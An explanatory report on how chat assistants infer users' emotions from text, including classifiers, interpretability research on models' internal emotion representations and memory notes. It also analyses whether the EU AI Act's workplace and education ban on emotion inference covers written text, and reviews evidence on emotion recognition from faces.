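# Emotion inference by chat assistants and the legal limits on emotion recognition

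## How a chat assistant infers what a user feels

A chat assistant is a product that runs on a language model, a program trained to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose examples. Companion chatbots are a narrower type, marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. People tell these products a lot about how they feel, often without meaning to, and the replies tend to change accordingly. Emotion inference means any automated step that attributes a feeling or mood to a person, from any kind of data, whether or not the attribution is true.

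The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inference from biometric data such as faces and voices, which would exclude typed messages. Whether the ban should exclude text depends on whether the reasons for it also apply to text, and whether detecting a user's feelings makes it easier to manipulate that user. Both are hard to judge without knowing what the software does with a message.

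### What one message gives away

Suppose an assistant is helping a user with a quarterly report at 11:40 p.m. The user has mentioned that a manager moved the deadline forward. When the assistant suggests leaving the last part for the morning, the user types, "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight."

The crudest way to infer a feeling from this message is to count words. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, built such a counter as a baseline, with lists of positive and negative words and a score of (positive − negative) / (positive + negative). If "fine" is on the positive list and no other word in the message is on either list, the score is +1, the highest possible. A colleague would probably guess from the hour, the moved deadline, the word "just", and the fact that nobody had asked how the user was that the user is tired, perhaps resentful, and not keen to discuss it. The colleague could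 also be wrong, since some people who say they are fine mean it.

People often confuse sentiment, emotion, mood and mental health. Sentiment is a property of the text, such as whether its words are positive. Emotion is what the author feels at a particular moment, usually about something, such as irritation at a manager. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything, so one message is weak evidence of it. Mental health concerns how someone is doing over weeks or months, and a clinician would want far more than a chat log to assess it. A system can identify the sentiment correctly but misjudge the emotion. It can also identify a user's current emotion correctly but make a serious mistake by concluding that the user is depressed.

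### A separate classifier

One way to infer a user's feeling from a message is to run a classifier alongside the assistant. This separate program takes in the message and returns a label from a fixed list, or a score.

A classifier can find only the emotions on the list its designer chose. One common list has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*). It has no entry for tired resignation. A designer can instead score valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (how activated the person is), which would handle the midnight message better but would not identify the specific emotion. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) criticizes category lists for folding frustration into anger and leaving out whom or what the emotion is about.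 The target matters in a conversation because annoyance at the manager calls for a different reply than annoyance at the assistant.

Older classifiers used features that researchers picked by hand, and later ones used neural networks that could do only the task they were trained for. Wu and colleagues describe a shift towards asking a general language model instead. The developer gives the model the message and a question, such as "Which of these emotions does the writer express?", and the model generates the answer one word-piece at a time. So the classifier may well be the same kind of model as the assistant, or even the same model with a different prompt.

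This route is distinct because it produces a label, which a company can log, count, set a threshold on and check for errors. Ifländer and colleagues point out that a label may inform a human decision or directly trigger an automatic response. One use is distress detection, which looks for users who may be suicidal or in crisis.

### The model's own representation

An assistant can respond to a feeling without any of that machinery. A language model turns each piece of text (a token) into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers using the tokens that came before, and the final layer's numbers determine the next word. The numbers tend to encode whatever helps to predict that word. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains that this includes emotion because a frustrated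 customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model predicts what people write better if it represents how they feel.

Researchers look for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers instead of on the text. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, using 6,800 short accounts of events with self-reported emotions from a list of 13. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle. In the smallest model, which has 16 layers, it peaked by layer 10.

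A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the models use it, Tak and colleagues copied activations produced by one text into the processing of another text with a different emotion, then checked whether the answer switched to the first text's emotion. Copying in the early layers had no effect, but copying from the middle layers onward often switched the answer.

They then tried something more specific. Appraisal theory, a school in psychology, holds that emotions come from how people evaluate a situation: was it pleasant, was it my doing, was it somebody else's? For each such judgement $a$ the researchers found a direction in the model's internal space, removed the part that overlapped with the other judgements, and added the remainder $z_a$ to the hidden state $x$:

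$$x \leftarrow x + \beta \frac{z_a}{\|z_a\|}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. At layer 9 of the smallest model, pushing towards "somebody else did this" produced more answers of anger, and pushing away from it produced more guilt. This is about the right question to ask of the midnight message. If the manager caused the late night, the user may be angry. If the user put the report off for a week, guilt is more likely, and the words could be identical.

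Tak and colleagues analysed only the texts on which the model and the human label agreed, so their results show how the models identify emotions correctly, but not how often they do. Many accounts in such datasets also name the feeling outright ("I was devastated"), so a probe might be detecting only those words.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, addressed that second problem with 96 vignettes that contain no emotion words. One about grief describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn. In all six models tested, a probe separated the vignettes from 96 neutral texts on the same topics with an AUROC of 1.000, meaning that every emotional text scored above every neutral one. Scores for identifying which of eight emotions was present fell by 1 to 7 percent without the keywords, and by less in the larger models. So language models do more than spot emotion words.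 But the perfect score also suggests that the test was easy. One person wrote all the vignettes, and an urn on a kitchen table is a much stronger cue than a message like "I'm fine."

Models' outputs show the same gap between detecting a feeling and naming it. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models short scenarios followed by "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words. The larger models arranged the words in a tree much like the one psychologists use, with optimism as a kind of joy. In a related test, the largest model picked the exact word 15.2% of the time and the right broad family 87.1%.

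Probing requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers work on open models, and the most detailed account of a commercial assistant comes from its maker. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was one direction per emotion, an "emotion vector", whose activity they could follow through real conversations.

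Context mattered a great deal. In one test, a user writes that married life has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in exactly the same words. The model's late layers still represented the difference during the identical sentence, and it was very pronounced just before the reply. This is presumably how a moved deadline affects the model's reading of "I'm fine". The researchers also found a representation of "deflected emotion", for characters who stay outwardly calm where one would expect anger, which is even closer to the "I'm fine" case.

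In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose in the message went from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector rose sharply in the late layers. The message is cheerful, and the user apparently is too, but the vector reflects the danger of the situation. Anyone who took its activity as a measure of the user's emotion would wrongly conclude that the user was terrified.

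The model has one set of representations for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly unrelated set for the other party's. It uses these for any pair of characters and has no special set for the user. Activity at the start of the assistant's turn predicted the emotional content of the reply (correlation 0.87) better than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59), so the assistant's side is not just a copy of the user's. The researchers did not find a representation that continuously tracked anyone's emotional state. A probe they trained for that purpose did well on their own dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotion in them. The model seems to recompute the relevant emotion as it goes, using earlier text when necessary.

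*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, but that this falls short of the "functional emotions" Anthropic describes because nothing in the model reorganises its processing the way an emotion does in an animal. That may be right, but it concerns the model's own emotions, and learned concepts are enough for inferring what a user feels.

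A more relevant worry is that the directions probes find may not be the ones that drive the reply. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for changing the output. Interventions are therefore better evidence than probes of what drives a reply. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports interventions that moved a model's classification of a text to a chosen emotion, with over 80% success for most emotions. However, the model was classifying text on request, and the evidence for a similar effect on its replies to users in conversation is more indirect.

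The model uses these numbers to compute the next word, and nobody writes down a label such as "user: resentful" in the process. A company could turn the numbers into a label, since a probe that runs on live conversations is a classifier. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using their probes as live monitors, though mainly to track the model's own reactions rather than the user's feelings.

### Memory and profiles

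A record of a user's feelings can also outlast the conversation, because many assistants now keep notes on their users and use them in later chats. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 such notes from ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under EU privacy law and donated it. They found no request to save anything in 96% of cases, though they searched for words like "remember" and "store" and so would have missed indirect requests. By their count, 52% of the notes held psychological information, mostly wishes and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of that group, or about 150 notes, which is 7% of the total.

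Dash and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT favours durable facts over passing states, and the numbers support that reading. But one of their examples of an emotion, "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family", already describes more than a passing state. Once saved, it becomes a description of the person, and ChatGPT may start from it in a conversation about holiday plans a month later.

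Most notes that a chat assistant saves about a user stay close to what the user said. When the researchers had a language model grade the notes, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana and got the note "User likes Nirvana", which is harmless. Inferring "User struggles with stress" from a few late nights would be a similarly small leap, but less harmless. Still, most notes are probably dull. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, kirangarimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 users and found most of them mundane.

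These figures describe an older system of itemised notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes a replacement that runs in the background and uses many past chats to keep an updated picture of the user. The company's examples are camera equipment, a trip to Singapore and a vegetarian diet. Users can view a summary, but according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it may omit details, and switching Memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using context for limited safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues nonetheless found health information in the notes of 35% of their participants. Notes about stress or loneliness are borderline cases of sensitive information.

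### Inferring, recording, acting

Inferring a feeling, recording it and acting on it are separate steps, and any of them can happen without the others. An assistant that answers a midnight message a little more gently and keeps nothing has inferred and acted. A workplace tool that stores a frustration score nobody looks at has inferred and recorded. If a user writes "I'm exhausted" and the assistant saves it, the assistant has recorded a feeling with hardly any inference. Fabiano (2025), in *Affective Computing and Emotional Data*, makes a related distinction between emotional data that people provide with informed consent, as in a research study, and data that systems gather passively from everyday use. Chat messages mostly belong to the second kind, even when users are open about their feelings.

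The objections to emotion inference attach to different steps. Privacy complaints are strongest against the record, and complaints about manipulation concern the action.

Inferring what a user feels is the step that a general assistant can least easily give up. "Great, it deleted my file again" is a complaint, and an assistant that took it as praise could not help properly. The user with the Tylenol needs a reply that addresses the danger, not the good mood. There is also no obvious part to remove, because no one added the emotion representations as a feature. Keeman found the same representations in base models, before any training as assistants, and Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that Claude's are largely inherited from its initial training on human text.

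A company can choose not to run an emotion classifier, keep users' feelings out of the assistant's memory, and train the assistant not to comment on a user's state unless asked. An outsider could check at least some of these measures. A rule against inferring emotion at all would be very hard to follow, and harder to verify, if it also covered the model's internal representations.

### The AI Act in brief

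The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly according to the risk of each use. It prohibits a short list of practices. It permits high-risk systems but imposes duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. For some other systems it requires only transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and it does not regulate most of the rest. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The obligations fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it under their own authority. For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a firm that gives it to its staff is a deployer.

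Each of the regulated levels has rules on emotion. The high-risk and transparency rules apply to an "emotion recognition system", which Article 3(39) defines as AI that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The prohibition for workplaces and schools refers to AI systems that infer emotions, and its text mentions neither "emotion recognition system" nor biometric data.

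## The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, and why written text falls outside it

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't limit the ban to particular kinds of data. Going by the wording alone, software that scores employees' chat messages for frustration is as illegal as software that scores their faces.

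The view that written text falls outside the ban comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect in February 2025. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle what the Act means, but the guidelines still have influence. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, repeats almost word for word that the ban is limited to biometric data.

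### How the ban came about

Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* welcomes the ban and notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not include it. Two EU data protection bodies asked for a ban in a joint opinion on the proposal: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They called using AI to infer a person's emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it generally prohibited, except in well-specified cases for health or research. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, quotes their opinion in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

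They got part of that. According to European Sources Online, the national governments settled their position in December 2022 and the European Parliament did so in June 2023. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. The final ban applies only at work and in education. It has an exception for medical and safety reasons and doesn't mention research, although the Act separately exempts AI built solely for scientific research.

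Both the joint opinion and Article 5(1)(f) use the words "to infer emotions of a natural person". If the negotiators borrowed them from the opinion, that may explain why the ban lacks the term that the rest of the Act uses for such systems, but it would not show what they intended. The authorities' sentence was not limited to biometric data, so the negotiators may have meant the ban to cover all kinds of data, or they may have failed to adjust the wording to the Act's definitions.

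### The four reasons in Recital 44

The reasons for this ban are in Recital 44. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create or override a rule.

The recital first cites "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of AI that identifies or infers emotions, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express an emotion in the same way. It lists as key shortcomings limited reliability (the systems make too many mistakes), lack of specificity (the signs they rely on could point to several different emotions) and limited generalisability (results from one group of people may not hold for another).

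The recital next presents discriminatory outcomes and intrusion into people's "rights and freedoms" as consequences of the weak science, linking them to it with the word "Therefore". The European Commission takes these rights and freedoms to include privacy, human dignity and freedom of thought. The reasoning works for discrimination, since a system that learned how people in one culture show anger will probably make more mistakes about people from another. It is unconvincing for intrusion, because a system that correctly detects an employee's resentment intrudes on that employee's private life at least as much as one that gets it wrong. So if inference from text turned out to be accurate, the objections about science and discrimination would weaken, but the objection about privacy would get stronger.

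The remaining reason is that workers and students depend on the institutions that would be monitoring them. According to the recital, this imbalance of power, combined with the intrusiveness of the systems, could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups. Of the four reasons, only this one explains why the ban is limited to workplaces and schools.

Much of the evidence behind the scientific objection is about faces. The European Commission supports its doubts about accuracy with a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which examined research on inferring emotion from facial movements. Critics who want a stricter ban, such as the US privacy group EPIC, rely on similar evidence. When the Dutch data protection authority asked for views on the prohibition, EPIC (2024) urged it to define emotion recognition broadly and allow no exemptions, or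 only narrow ones. EPIC argued that the technology relies on heavily criticised studies claiming that emotions correspond closely to specific facial expressions and are universal across cultures. This is a good objection to inferring anger from a scowl, but it doesn't apply to inferring anger from the sentence "I am furious with my manager."

### Placing on the market, putting into service, or use

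A system is illegal under Article 5(1)(f) only if it meets all four conditions. One is that somebody places the system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it. Placing on the market means supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of a business. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that this includes free supply, so a free chat assistant can be placed on the market too. The Act does not define "use", but the European Commission takes it to cover any moment after a system is placed on the market. The ban applies to both providers and deployers, so a vendor that sells a tool for tracking employees' anger would be breaking the law, and so would an employer that ran it.

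The ban is harder to apply to systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a program that transcribes meetings and can also infer the participants' emotions. The Act's wording suggests that purpose matters. Article 5(1)(f) refers to putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", and Recital 44 refers to systems "intended to be used to detect the emotional state of individuals". But a footnote in the Commission's guidelines suggests that the ban on placing a system on the market may apply even if the technology is only capable of inferring emotions.

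Every chat assistant can do that. As long as the ban covers only biometric data, the footnote makes little difference to an assistant that handles only text. If the ban also covered text, the footnote could make it illegal to sell almost any assistant to an employer, which the legislators almost certainly did not intend.

### Inferring emotions

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers both "identifying" and "inferring" emotions, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) uses only the word "infer". According to the European Commission, a system identifies an emotion when it matches someone's expression to an emotion that a developer programmed in, and infers one when it works the emotion out by its own analysis, including machine learning. The Commission concludes that the ban covers both, because inferring generally includes identifying. The Dutch data protection authority takes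 the same view.

Recital 18 gives eleven examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, contempt and amusement. The Commission treats the list as open and interprets "emotion" broadly, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by claiming to detect an "angry attitude". Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that warns a tired pilot. Nor does it cover merely detecting an obvious expression. A broadcaster may count how often its news presenters smile, but a system that concludes from the smiles that a presenter is happy is recognising an emotion.

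These distinctions are awkward to apply to a conversation. If the ban covered text, a system could legally infer that the user who typed "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight" at 11:40 p.m. was tired, but not that the user was resentful, even though a sensible reply might depend on both. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar problem with faces, where signs of pain or fatigue can look like signs of emotion. It also points out that the rules don't distinguish emotion from mood, so it is unclear whether the ban covers detecting a mood.

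The definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Forum therefore thinks that inferring intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign, may be legal. It also says that Recital 44 does not mention intentions, but this is wrong, since the recital refers to "emotions or intentions" where it discusses discrimination and intrusion. The European Commission treats the ban as covering both. This is consistent with its view that the ban is limited to biometric data, because it applies the whole definition, which includes both intentions and the biometric requirement.

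### Workplaces and education institutions

The European Commission defines a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or an organisation they belong to. The definition covers contractors, trainees and volunteers. It also covers job applicants, because the imbalance of power already exists during recruitment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch authority also counts working from home and distance learning.

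Whether the ban applies depends on whose emotions the system infers. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may use the same technology on its customers, for example to help employees cope with angry callers. Some systems unavoidably analyse both employees and customers. Software that detects aggressive behaviour in a football stadium will also analyse the security staff. The Commission considers this legal because the staff are not the main target, provided that the deployer takes precautions and the analysis does not harm the employees.

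"Education institutions" covers public and private institutions at every level, including vocational training, and extends to admissions. The ban covers an app that uses emotion recognition to teach a language if a school requires students to use it, but not if someone uses it independently.

The Commission also allows some training uses, although Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for training. A call centre may let employees practise with emotion recognition if the results never reach the personnel department and cannot affect a promotion. Trainee actors and teachers may use it in role-play if it does not affect their grades. These examples make more sense if the main concern is power than if it is scientific reliability, because using a system for practice does not make it more reliable.

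### Medical and safety reasons

The European Commission interprets the exception strictly, citing the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights. It takes therapeutic uses to mean uses of medical devices with a CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. Neither Article 5(1)(f) nor Recital 44 mentions that mark, but the recital supports a strict reading because it refers to systems placed on the market "strictly" for medical or safety reasons.

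General monitoring of stress does not qualify for the medical exception, nor does measuring well-being, motivation or job satisfaction. The Commission states that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education remains illegal. This is quite a strict interpretation, since depression is a medical condition and most people would consider finding and helping depressed employees a medical reason. The interpretation also glosses over the difference between an emotion and a medical condition. The Commission presumably worries that employers would use such systems for other purposes, or that employees could not really refuse them.

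"Safety" covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may not measure employees' anxiety in general, but may do so where stress or distraction would put them in specific danger, such as when they work with dangerous machines or chemicals. The employer may not then use the data to assess performance. Helping an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions is one of the few examples the Commission accepts as medical.

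Even a use that qualifies must be strictly necessary, with limits on how long it lasts and whom it affects. The employer has to consider whether something less intrusive would work, and cannot simply cite its own business needs. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion first.

It is illegal for an employer to use a tool that analyzes employees' voices for signs of burnout, even with good intentions. But under the Commission's interpretation, the ban doesn't cover a tool that searches their emails for the same signs, so the employer needs no exception to use one.

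### Why the Commission excludes text

The European Commission argues, in only a few sentences, that the ban should cover only inference from biometric data. It concedes that Article 5(1)(f) does not refer to "emotion recognition systems", the term that Article 3(39) defines by reference to biometric data. But the Act's high-risk and transparency rules do use that term, and the Commission concludes that "for consistency reasons" the ban should have a similar scope to the rules for "other emotion recognition systems".

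Calling the systems covered by the high-risk and transparency rules "other" emotion recognition systems assumes that the systems in Article 5(1)(f) are emotion recognition systems too, which is the point in dispute. Consistency is a legitimate consideration when interpreting a law, but the Commission does not explain why it should outweigh the legislators' choice of different words.

The guidelines illustrate the limit with a system that analyses written text "to define the style or the tone of a certain article". This is a very easy case, because the tone of an article is sentiment, which a system can measure without attributing a feeling to anyone. Such analysis would probably be outside the ban even if the ban covered every kind of data. A student who tells a school's assistant about a bad week is a much harder case, because the system infers how that student feels.

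The example therefore allows the reading that the ban covers analysis of a person's messages but not of documents. The Commission later rules out that reading in paragraph 265 of the February 2025 version, which lists systems that infer emotions and sentiments "not on the basis of biometric data" as out of scope. A student's messages are not biometric data, at least if the system uses only the words and ignores things like typing rhythm, which the Commission counts as biometric.

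In the next paragraph, the Commission says that emotion recognition systems for addressing customers are legal under this provision, "whether based on biometric data or not". This contradicts its own definition, which covers only systems that use biometric data. The inconsistency has no legal effect, but it is a sign of how unnatural the definition is. In ordinary language, someone who infers anger from an email has recognised an emotion.

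### The case for each interpretation

Someone who thinks the ban covers text can point to the neighbouring prohibition. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise people "based on their biometric data" to infer things like their religion or sexual orientation, but the emotion ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. Nor does it use the term "emotion recognition system", which the Act defines as limited to biometric data and uses elsewhere. A court would normally want some explanation for these omissions.

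The ban's purpose also partly supports covering written text, because an employer has the same power over an employee whether its software analyses a face or a message. The Commission cites the protection of fundamental rights as a reason to interpret the exception narrowly, and it interprets "workplace" and "emotion" broadly. It never explains why the same aim should not also lead it to interpret the data covered by the ban broadly.

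There are better arguments for the biometric limit than the one the Commission gives. One is based on the structure of Recital 44. The opening sentence, on weak science, is about all AI that infers emotions. The sentence on discrimination and intrusion is about systems that infer emotions "on the basis of their biometric data", and the sentence on unequal power is about "such systems", which refers back to the biometric ones. The recital then concludes that the law should prohibit systems for detecting people's emotional state at work and in education. Since three of the four reasons are about biometric systems, it would be odd if they led to a conclusion about all systems. But the concluding sentence has no biometric limit, so the recital does not settle the matter.

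Recital 54 is stronger evidence. It classifies as high-risk those emotion recognition systems "that are not prohibited under this Regulation". This wording implies that some emotion recognition systems are illegal and the rest are high-risk, which is how the Commission understands the Act. If the ban also covered text, these categories would be inconsistent. Inferring a person's anger from messages would be illegal in an office, but the same inference in a shop would not count as emotion recognition, so the Act's duties for such systems would not apply.

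Language models represent the feelings of the people they are talking to as part of predicting text, and nobody can easily remove that. If "AI systems to infer emotions" included any system that detects a feeling in a message, a company that gave its employees a chat assistant might be breaking the law if one of them complained to it. A court could avoid this by applying the ban only to systems whose purpose is to infer emotions, and the Act's wording offers some support for that reading. But the boundary would be hard to draw for an assistant whose maker deliberately trains it to respond to distress.

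The two interpretations lead to different results in only some cases:

| System | Article 5(1)(f) as worded | The Commission's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam software that tracks call-centre employees' anger | Illegal | Illegal |
| Classifier that scores employees' chat messages for frustration | Illegal | Outside the ban |
| The same classifier, used on customers' messages | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
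| Voice analysis to detect burnout in employees | Illegal, unless this is a "medical" reason | Illegal |
| Email analysis to detect burnout in employees | Illegal, unless this is a "medical" reason | Outside the ban |
| Workplace assistant that answers a stressed user more gently | Unclear; depends on whether purpose matters | Outside the ban, if it uses only text |

The second row matters most. Such a classifier's only purpose is to infer emotions, so the practical worry about general assistants does not apply to it. An employer could use it for much the same surveillance the ban was meant to stop.

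Defenders of a narrow ban can also appeal to the balance the Act is supposed to strike. The European Commission describes its approach as protecting fundamental rights proportionately while promoting innovation and legal certainty. Certainty matters a lot when a practice is banned outright and the fines are very large. A company can usually tell whether its software processes faces or voices, but it would have a harder time telling whether the software infers emotions from text.

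However, the ban's limit to biometric data depends on a disputed definition. The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The Commission applies the AI Act's broader definition. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that this disregards Recital 14, which requires interpreting the AI Act's notion of biometric data in light of the GDPR's. If a court read Recital 14 to mean that the data must be able to identify someone, many systems that analyse faces or voices would also fall outside the ban.

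The Forum has found a tension, but the rest of Recital 14 favours the Commission. The recital says that biometric data can allow the authentication, identification or categorisation of people and "the recognition of emotions". So the legislators seem to have seen recognising emotions as a use of biometric data separate from identifying people.

The Future of Privacy Forum accepts the Commission's conclusion about text and writes that the ban "expressly" separates biometric inference from every other kind. The Commission's guidelines do this, but the article containing the ban does not, so readers who rely on such summaries could easily think the legislators had settled the question.

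### What a court could decide

The Court of Justice could adopt the Commission's position. If it did, it would probably rely more on Recitals 44 and 54 than on the appeal to consistency, and inferring emotions from text would be outside the ban as long as the Act's wording stayed the same.

It could instead apply Article 5(1)(f) as worded, to any kind of data, and limit the ban according to the system's purpose. Tools that score employees' or students' messages for emotion would then be illegal, while general assistants would mostly remain legal. This would bring the law closer to the concern about unequal power, but it would create an awkward gap between what is illegal at work and what is barely regulated elsewhere. The exception would also matter much more, because a school that ran distress detection on its students' chats would have to show that it was protecting life or health. It could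 probably show this for a risk of suicide but not for general unhappiness.

A less likely way to bring written text under the ban would be to keep the limit to biometric data but read that term more broadly. The definition includes "behavioural characteristics", and choosing one's words is behaviour in the everyday sense. But the European Commission's examples of behavioural biometrics all involve the body, such as gait, signature, voice or eye movements. A court would also have good reason to avoid treating vocabulary as biometric data, because doing so would affect every other rule in the Act that uses the term.

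A court seems somewhat more likely to uphold the Commission's conclusion than to reject it. The wording favours including text, but the structure of the Act and most of Recital 44 favour excluding it, and the court might hesitate to expose companies to heavy fines for doing what the Commission had told them was legal.

Article 2(11) of the Act lets member states keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and the Act may also allow collective agreements that do the same. A member state could therefore ban the inference of emotions from employees' messages now, however the Court might later interpret Article 5(1)(f). Article 2(11) covers only workers, so it does not provide for similar laws to protect students.

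### Penalties, enforcement and the 2026 amendment

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the opening post of the Future of Privacy Forum's series. These are the highest fines in the Act. Authorities have been able to impose them since August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. As of early 2026, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions.

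The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. It added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. It did not change Article 5(1)(f) or the definitions of biometric data and of an emotion recognition system.

The Commission's guidelines had been public for well over a year when the legislators amended the Act, but their failure to correct its interpretation is only weak evidence that they accepted it. The amendment was mainly meant to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties, and the legislators reopened the list of prohibitions in response to a particular scandal-prone technology. Neither suggests that they considered emotion inference and decided to leave the rule on it unchanged.

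The amendment does change who would enforce the ban against the makers of chat assistants. When one company develops both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office now has exclusive authority over that company. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which has concluded that text is outside the ban, so the Office is unlikely to bring a case that depends on the opposite view. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must respond within four months but may decline if it gives reasons.

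An employer that used ChatGPT to score its employees' messages would answer to its national authority, because the AI Office's exclusive authority covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the national authority followed the wording of Article 5(1)(f) and fined the employer, the employer could challenge the fine, and the national court could refer the question of biometric data to the Court of Justice.

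## Tests of how well language models read emotion from text

The first two reasons in Recital 44, weak science and discriminatory outcomes, are claims about how well the technology works, so evidence can support or undermine them. The evidence behind the recital was mostly about faces.

### What the research on faces found

By the late 2010s, companies were selling software that supposedly identified people's emotions from video of their faces. Microsoft's Emotion API was meant to detect anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, which the company described as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions." The FBI and the agency that screens US airline passengers had trained staff to look for terrorists in much the same way.

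In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) checked whether research supported the idea that emotions can be read from faces. They reviewed studies of adults in developed countries and in small, remote societies, of infants and children, and of people blind from birth, and judged the results by three criteria. Reliability means people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face. Specificity means people make that face mainly when they feel that emotion, not when they are concentrating or squinting at a screen. Generalisability means both hold across situations, individuals and cultures. A system that relies on scowls will miss many angry people if reliability is low, and will label many calm people angry if specificity is low.

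Recital 44 uses nearly the same terms, so whoever drafted it had probably read the review or something based on it.

In a review, Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* summarises a meta-analysis of 76 studies that found the expected expression in only about 22% of emotional episodes. The meaning of an expression also varies between cultures. The Association for Psychological Science's short account of the review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, gives the example of Trobriand Islanders, who took the supposed expression of fear as a sign that someone intended to attack.

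Later work gives somewhat more support for reading emotion from faces. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports an experiment in which tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated facial expressions and described what they meant. The researchers found 28 dimensions of expression, which kept 63% of their meaning across the countries. But the experiment measured the meaning people give to a face they have made on request, while the products claimed to detect what people feel in everyday life.

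The Association for Psychological Science's account also includes a fourth criterion, validity, which the recital leaves out. A reading is valid if the person really has the inferred emotion. For text, this criterion is the hardest to meet and the one researchers test least.

### Whose label counts as correct

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that research on faces confuses how accurately observers judge someone's emotion with how they respond to the look of an expression, whatever the person feels. Research on text has the same problem. To score a model, researchers need a correct answer for each text. The easy way to get one is to ask strangers what the writer seems to feel, but the score then measures how well the model agrees with those strangers.

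The largest recent benchmark, *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), explicitly defines its target as perceived emotion, meaning what most people would believe the speaker might have felt. The benchmark was a competition that attracted over 700 participants and used more than 100,000 short texts in over 30 languages. Fluent speakers of each language marked which of six emotions they saw in a text and how intense each was. An emotion counted as present if at least two of them marked it and the average intensity was high enough.

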